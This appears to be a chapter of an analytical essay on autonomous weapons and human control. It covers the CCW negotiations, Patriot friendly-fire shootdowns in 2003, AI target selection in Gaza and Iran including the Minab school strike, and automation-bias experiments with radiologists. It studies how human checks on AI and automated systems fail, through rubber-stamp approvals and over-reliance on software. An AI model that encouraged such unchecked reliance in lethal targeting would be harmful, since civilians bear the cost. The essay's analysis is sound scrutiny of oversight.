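Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft known as the rolling text. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) prohibited attacks on civilians with lethal autonomous weapons and allowed only uses that comply with the law of war. It also called on states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons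 that cannot be used lawfully, and included a paragraph on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Much of this restated existing law, but the paragraph on control was more likely to create a new and specific duty.

The group adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires control and human judgment. It also calls for measures on responsibility and for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

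IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards from the agreement, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, but did not name the countries responsible.

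States also disagree about what the remaining text means. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. Under these readings, a state could accept the text without changing how it uses autonomous weapons.

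### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The table gives the positions some states took that autumn.

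| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| United Kingdom | Agree a new mandate within the CCW that commands broad support |
| China | Continue developing rules within the CCW, by consensus |
| Turkey | Keep to a framework that records common ground, with no binding instrument |
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
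| Russia | No new restrictions, because existing law is sufficient |

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the existing law for human decisions and that it leaves too much unsettled when software chooses the target. Russia replies that nobody has made a convincing case for more restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. They could do so if they identify targets better than soldiers under fire, but armed forces seldom publish the error rates needed to check this. States could also require testing and limits on use without giving up the benefit.

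The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with weaker alternatives beside them. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

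The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Groups of willing states did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set much stricter rules on human control, but it would not bind two of the countries whose weapons most concern its supporters.

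## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches a screen. A computer classifies the objects the radar tracks, for example as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery fires only with human approval in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

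The Patriot was conventional automation. Its computer applied criteria that engineers had written and did not learn from examples. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked lower down, where objects were much easier to confuse with one another.

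A weapon that uses machine learning can also meet conditions its designers did not expect, and its crew would have just as little time to notice. Its weaknesses would be harder to find. British investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a neural network has no list of criteria to examine, so investigators would have to test it.

### The three incidents

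At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

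The Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. In a minute, the crew could have watched the track for longer or radioed a neighbouring battery, whereas ten seconds would have left time for little more than deciding whether to fire.

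The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* dates the incident to 25 March. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. A reporter who was with the battery told CBS News that Patriot operators had been seeing ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. It is unclear whether the Patriot crew would have fired on the F-16.

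After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people time to check a target again.

This safeguard failed on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. According to the official findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook it for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. All three became more confident because their reports matched, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. White saw them and turned,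 but they followed and killed him. His father told CBS News that it was probably over within four seconds.

Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for the missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

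In the official account, people approved an attack on the wrong target, whereas in Hawley's nobody intended to attack yet. Neither account gives the time available for the decision. The officers could have left the launchers on standby or taken the batteries out of automatic mode. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley reports that the board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he considers unfair hindsight. US Central Command, which ran the war, said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

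### What the inquiries found

The British inquiry first criticised the classification criteria for being too broad. Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. Broad criteria have the same effect as a low decision threshold.

The second problem was IFF. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the crew got no warning of it. The aircraft may not have answered any IFF signal during the mission. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted mode "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

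The three safeguards that failed together in the Tornado shootdown (the classification, IFF and the human operator) were not fully independent, although *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes them that way. The computer counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of a hostile missile, and a correct reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then relied on both the classification and IFF. A single faulty power supply could therefore weaken all three safeguards at once, which makes such an accident much more likely than if it required three separate failures.

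The battery was also cut off from the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew who could see more of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The Defense Science Board found a similar problem across American air-defence systems, which could not reliably share and match their radar tracks. The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

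Inadequate training made these problems worse. The crew had practised recognising missiles in general, but not false alarms or the threats they would face from Iraq. In his 2007 report, Hawley quotes the Army's inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" and a culture of "trusting the system without question". It called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

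The Army had warnings before the war. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found very high rates of friendly fire in Patriot tests. In a later exercise, a battery would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation had its missiles been real. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had described the dangers of relying on automatic operation. An investigator who read the paper after the war told him he had predicted everything that happened.

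### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board gives the ratio as 4,000 to 1. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a very low rate of misclassification could make a large share of engagements wrong.

That share depends on what one counts. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American batteries, two of them against friendly aircraft. CBS News counts 12 because it includes the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it. A news report reproduced in *Nathan Dennis White* counts the 22 missiles fired, of which three or four hit the two aircraft.

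| What is counted | Friendly aircraft | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Engagements, including the F-16 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Missiles fired | 3 or 4 hits | 22 | 14% or 18% |
| Coalition flights | 2 | 41,000 | 0.005% |

An error on one flight in 20,500 thus made almost a fifth of the engagements wrong. If the error rate had been one in 1,000, the batteries would have attacked 41 friendly aircraft, and more than 80% of their engagements would have been wrong. To keep the share of wrong engagements below 2%, which would meet the first section's illustrative threshold for an attack, the error rate would have had to be below about one in 220,000.

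The number of flights is only a rough measure of exposure, because many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board thought Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was even lower.

A missing IFF reply was also poor evidence of an enemy missile, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. If the equipment had failed to answer on one flight in 100, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, so only about 2% of the objects that did not reply would have been enemy missiles.

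The base rate for anti-radiation missiles was probably close to zero, because aircraft usually launch them and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, who had overseen weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued that if the Patriot could not tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive firing rules.

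### What human supervision achieved

Scharre points out that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the launch. But the crew had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. The symbol on the screen showed that classification, which was already based partly on the missing IFF reply, and the data link that could have contradicted it had not arrived.

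Long quiet periods made checking harder. The general who asked for a study of the shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains that idle operators need time to work out what is going on. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

People may have prevented other shootdowns. The reporter at the battery near Najaf told CBS News that he saw operators staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Nobody has published a count of the false tracks on which crews held fire, so the share of the computer's errors that they caught is unknown.

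The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tested a larger command post to oversee firing decisions, but Hawley reports that friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent" in that test. The crews had completed their training courses but had not reached the required standard.

### Aegis and high-reliability organisations

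Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) looks at how the US Navy runs Aegis, an air-defence system on cruisers and destroyers that can also fire automatically. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), Scharre describes how the Navy then overhauled its crew training and adopted many practices of high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. He suggests that only such organisations can use autonomous weapons safely.

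Aegis also gives its crew finer control over the automation. The crew set rules in advance for which threats the ship may engage and how much human approval each kind of threat needs, and a separate switch blocks every launch until someone turns it. The Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. Its standby setting worked somewhat like the Aegis switch, but in Hawley's account the officer who took the launchers off standby did not realise that they would fire.

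Hawley's examples of high-reliability organisations include air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines. Such organisations study near misses closely, encourage people to propose different explanations for the same event, practise handling surprises and let anyone halt operations. They also keep a small group constantly informed about the whole operation, which the isolated battery in Kuwait could not do. The Army had gone to war without fixing errors it had seen in exercises. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still were not high-reliability organisations, and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

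Aegis crews still make such errors. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two American F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles during an attack from Yemen. The ship shot down one, whose crew had already ejected, and narrowly missed the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF and the data link had failed repeatedly in the weeks before, and that the ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The ship's crew believed both systems were working. After the first report that the ship was firing at friendly aircraft, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

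Navy investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, so human approval had failed here too. The case does not refute Scharre, because the crew had stopped following the practices he recommends, but it shows how easily that can happen. Proving that Aegis is safer than the Patriot would require error rates for both systems in similarly crowded skies, which neither service has published.

### The cost of waiting

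More checking takes time, and a delay can kill the people the battery is defending. In a large attack, a crew that had to approve each shot might not keep up. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. If one had hit a crowded camp, it could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did.

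After White's death, the Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took the Patriots out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so nobody knows what harm the restriction would have done.

Both kinds of error occurred in the Iran war in March 2026. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Radar had not detected the drone, so faster approval would not have saved them, but their deaths show that a missed threat can kill. Kuwaiti air defences also shot down three American F-15Es that month, as Toropin notes in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

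If a missile that gets through would kill 20 soldiers, a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, and only deaths count, the threshold rule is to fire when the chance of a real missile is above 2/22, or about 9%. Patriots fired at a supposed ballistic missile ten times, and nine of the targets were real missiles, so by this rule those shots were reasonable on average. The chance that a track was a real missile was lower than nine in ten, since crews also saw false tracks and held fire. Patriots fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile once, and the identification was wrong. The case for automatic fire is therefore much stronger against ballistic missiles.

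The harm from failing to intercept a missile also depends on where it will land. Patriot crews held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of their predicted impact areas, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

A crew can also wait before deciding whether to fire. If the crew in Kuwait had a minute, waiting even 20 seconds might have saved the Tornado and still left time to fire at a real missile. If they had less than ten seconds, waiting that long would have left no time to fire. Any rule that requires a pause has to account for how soon the missile would arrive.

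Several of the inquiries' recommendations would reduce the number of false alarms an operator has to judge, without delaying a shot at a real missile. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and reliable IFF. The British inquiry's reviewer wanted every crew to test its IFF after take-off and every kind of IFF failure to trigger a cockpit warning. Narrower classification criteria would also save time, but a battery set to detect only known Iraqi weapons could miss an unfamiliar one.

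## AI in target selection in the Gaza and Iran wars

The Patriot's computer classified objects already in the air and could launch missiles by itself. In the wars in Gaza and Iran, armed forces used software at an earlier stage, to sort intelligence and propose targets, while people ordered the attacks. These programs are decision-support systems, so rules for autonomous weapons, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, may not apply to them. The law of war still binds the people who order the attacks.

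### The reporting on Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a system that Israeli military intelligence used in Gaza. The article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known members to find people with similar features, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. The army chose the score above which someone counted as a suspected militant. The number of suspects depended on this decision threshold and peaked at 37,000.

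About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people flagged by Lavender and found that about 90% had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

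Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and that it several times authorised more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. The Conversation describes two related systems in the +972 reporting. Habsora, also called the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerted the army when someone flagged by Lavender returned home, often to their family.

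### The Israeli military's reply and later evidence

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published at the same time. It called some of the claims baseless and attributed others to a misunderstanding of its directives and of international law. It made four main points:

- The military does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information about militants up to date, and it is not a list of people whom the army may attack.
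- Analysts must examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.
- Officers must assess the military advantage and the expected civilian harm of each attack, and they do not attack if the harm would be excessive.
- The military has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The statement gave no alternative figures for the error rate, the length of the checks or the permitted civilian deaths.

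The two accounts differ partly because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, and people under pressure may not follow a directive. But the accounts also contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant.

Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning in 2021 to find likely Hamas members by their similarity to known ones. He stressed that people made the decisions. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in an attack. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had acted lawfully.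 Neither newspaper tested the claims of a 10% error rate and 20-second checks, so those figures still depend on the officers who spoke to +972.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

If 37,000 people were flagged and 10% of the flags were wrong, Lavender flagged about 3,700 people by mistake. The 10% is an estimate from a sample. If the sample contained 300 people, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or from 2,600 to 5,100 people. The army might also have used a different threshold for flagging people when it drew the sample than when the list was longest, and a lower threshold would normally mean a higher share of wrong flags.

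As with the drone software, so many flags could be wrong despite a high specificity because the base rate was low. Gaza had more than two million residents, nearly all of them non-militants, so 3,700 wrong flags would mean the software left about 99.8% of non-militants unflagged. A 90% chance that a flag is right is also well below the first section's illustrative 98% threshold for an attack.

The number of people Israel killed because of Lavender's mistakes could be lower or higher than 3,700. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and officers may have rejected some names, but bombing the home of one wrongly flagged man can also kill his family and neighbours. The true share of wrong targets could also be higher than 10%, because the sample measured ties to Hamas, a looser standard than being someone the army may lawfully attack.

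### Identification, civilian deaths and verification

Public arguments about these systems often run together three quantities, which have different causes and need different remedies.

| Quantity | The question it answers | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | How often is the person or building not a military target? | Better intelligence, a higher decision threshold |
| Expected civilian deaths | How many bystanders will an attack on a real target probably kill? | A smaller weapon, another time or place, a lower permitted number |
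| Failure to verify | How often does nobody check that the information is still true? | Recent images, a required date for each check |

An army can have a low rate of wrong identification and still kill many civilians. In a hypothetical example, an army attacks 1,000 people at home, 10% of them wrongly identified, and each attack kills the target and five bystanders. It kills 900 militants and 5,100 civilians, of whom 100 are misidentified targets and 5,000 are bystanders. Perfect identification would have prevented 100 attacks and 600 civilian deaths, but the other 4,500 civilians would still have died in attacks on real militants. This is why Lavender's accuracy matters less to the civilian death toll than how many bystanders an army is willing to kill.

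Failure to verify is a procedural fault that often does no harm, because most military bases are still military bases a year later. It leads to a wrong identification when the site has changed. But checking recent images would not prevent every wrong identification. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Americans had watched the victims' car by drone for hours, so their images were current, but they misunderstood what they saw.

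### American targeting software in the Iran war

The main American program in the 2026 war with Iran was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its role at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it, including which munitions to use.

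*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to assigning an aircraft, so the figure does not show how many targets the software chose.

Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, within Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) states that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same output if one calls a "target" what the other calls a "point of interest".

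Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the war, acknowledged that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that people approved the strikes, according to a summary by Particle.news. The US military has not published how many targets software proposed, how many proposals people rejected or how many attacks hit the wrong target.

The nearest thing to a public error rate comes from 2024 data cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may have improved since then, and the test measured only object recognition in images, which is just one of Maven's functions.

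### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed, including at least 123 children. It identified 157 of them by name. Iranian officials first gave higher totals, but in April the local prosecutor reduced the official figure to 156. Weapons experts identified remnants at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran is known to have.

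The school building once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the school later had its own entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Airwars cites Reuters reporting that the walls were visible from space by 2018 and that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils.

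Unnamed officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. By their account, Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as a military target. Officers are supposed to check such older data against recent images. The officials did not know why nobody had done so.

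The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. When the missiles struck, that record was almost seven years old, and the data it should have corrected was about ten or more years out of date. CNN reported in July that military personnel had also ignored warnings about old information in the database, according to Sgourdou (2026) of HuffPost Greece. If so, connecting the two systems would have fixed only part of the problem.

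The United States has officially published very little of this. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the Minab strike "correlated with a US strike" but did not accept responsibility, and he said the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base. He confirmed that he had ordered a fuller investigation under an outside organisation and expected it to end soon (Airwars quotes the exchange). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would hold it back until after 3 November at the earliest.

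### Whether AI contributed to the strike

Early accounts mostly did not blame the software. The officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a list of preselected targets that American analysts had built over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it had already identified.

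A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the investigation drew on officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, which found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. That headline overstates AI's role, because AI was only one of the causes the officials listed. A Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report on ifeng (2026) adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

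These accounts are compatible. People could have put the school on the list long before the war without AI, and others could later have failed to check it because they thought Maven would. That would be an unusual kind of automation bias, in which staff relied on the software for a warning that it never gave and may not have been able to give. Gaube and colleagues found a similar gap between two overseers in hiring.

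Nobody has established publicly whether Maven or Claude processed the school's record, ranked it or assigned the missiles to it. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, which Albergotti's sources describe as normal practice when a reviewer notices something odd. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the claim of over-reliance rests on officials whom the public cannot question.

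This kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The American airstrike killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Crootof therefore blames the Pentagon as an institution for preventable targeting mistakes. That is persuasive about the old data, but an institution is also responsible for how its staff use software, so blaming the Pentagon doesn't rule out that the software contributed.

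### What a human approval is worth

The reported human checks in Gaza left little time to find an error, though officials often cite human approval as reassurance. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 people on the reported Lavender list in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the checks would take 37,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 18 people. According to Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200 complained in a 2021 book that people were a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. Shortening the checks removes the bottleneck in approval but also defeats most of their purpose, which is to catch errors.

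The content of the check matters as much as its length. Confirming that a target is a man would catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to a woman. It would not catch some of the mistakes the officers described, such as flagging a man who shared a militant's name or a police officer whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's. If, for example, 95% of the wrongly flagged people were men, even a check performed without mistakes would have left about 3,500 of the 3,700 errors on the list.

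Speed is a weaker explanation for what happened at Minab. If the school was on a list of preselected targets, analysts had years to compare it with new images, and reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Several people may well have approved the target, but if they all relied on the same database entry, their approvals were not independent checks, and another approver would have added little. The Patriot officers in 2003 were similarly reassured by one another's reports.

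Speed could still have mattered indirectly, because a longer list leaves less time for each site. If 1,000 targets each needed two hours of checking, the work would take 250 analysts an eight-hour day. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had been cutting staff who could do such work. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Hegseth also made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders make sure targets are military, according to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2026). Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough as AI reduces the time available to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

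The argument for the software is that it can also improve verification. The Israeli military describes its database as a way to keep intelligence current, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. A program can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public records than an analyst could, and the school appeared even in a list of Iranian businesses. The argument is plausible, but no published test has measured how often such a program catches a site that has changed use.

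Suppose five of the 1,000 sites on a target list have become civilian. People checking by hand would notice three of them. Software would flag four, along with 5% of the unchanged sites, so analysts would have about 54 cases to examine.

| Who checks for changes | Civilian sites left on the list, on average |
|---|---|
| People only | 2 |
| Software only | 1 |
| People and software, with independent errors | 0.4 |
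| Nobody, because staff wrongly assume that the software does | 5 |

The numbers are again illustrative. Results are best when people use the software and keep checking as carefully as before, and worst when they stop checking because they expect the software to do something it doesn't do. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, who sees a role for both people and machines, warned Albergotti that relying too much on machine output could cut human review short.

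An armed force could reduce that danger by letting such software only suspend a target, never confirm one. A false alarm would then take up an analyst's time and sometimes let a real target escape, but if the software missed an error, the ordinary human check would still be in place. The system could also block any fixed target that lacked a recent, dated image and the name of the person who had examined it. That rule needs no AI, and it would have required someone to look at the painted sports field in Minab before the missile launch.

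## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's errors the checker catches. Suppose software and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are independent, the radiologist misses 10% of the cancers that the software missed, so 1% of all cancers go undetected. If the radiologist instead misses 60% of the cancers that the software missed, 6% of all cancers go undetected.

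A checker can do this much worse on cases the machine missed for two reasons. First, some cancers are hard for anyone to see, so people and software tend to miss the same ones. Second, because of automation bias, a radiologist may search less carefully when the software has marked nothing. Automation bias can also lead people to act on a false alarm that they would have dismissed without the software.

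People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the example, the software flags 90% of the cancers. If the radiologist wrongly dismisses one in twenty of these, another 4.5% of all cancers go undetected. Added to the 6%, that makes 10.5%, slightly more than the 10% the software would have missed alone.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

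The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

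| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the 12 wrong. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists did not also grade the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been harder. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product they use every day.

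In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the software and 39% with it.

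When readers used the software, they therefore missed 61% of the cancers it missed, almost exactly the figure in the example above. Without it, they missed 29% of those cancers. If the software missed 10% of all cancers, the software and the reader would both miss 6.1% of all cancers if the reader could see its output, compared with 2.9% if the reader worked independently. An eye tracker recorded fewer fixations per second on the cancers the software missed when readers used it (0.44 compared with 0.47), which suggests that they searched less actively.

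False prompts did less harm. On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because each prompt came with a suspicion score and low scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it without the software, but only two did so with the software.

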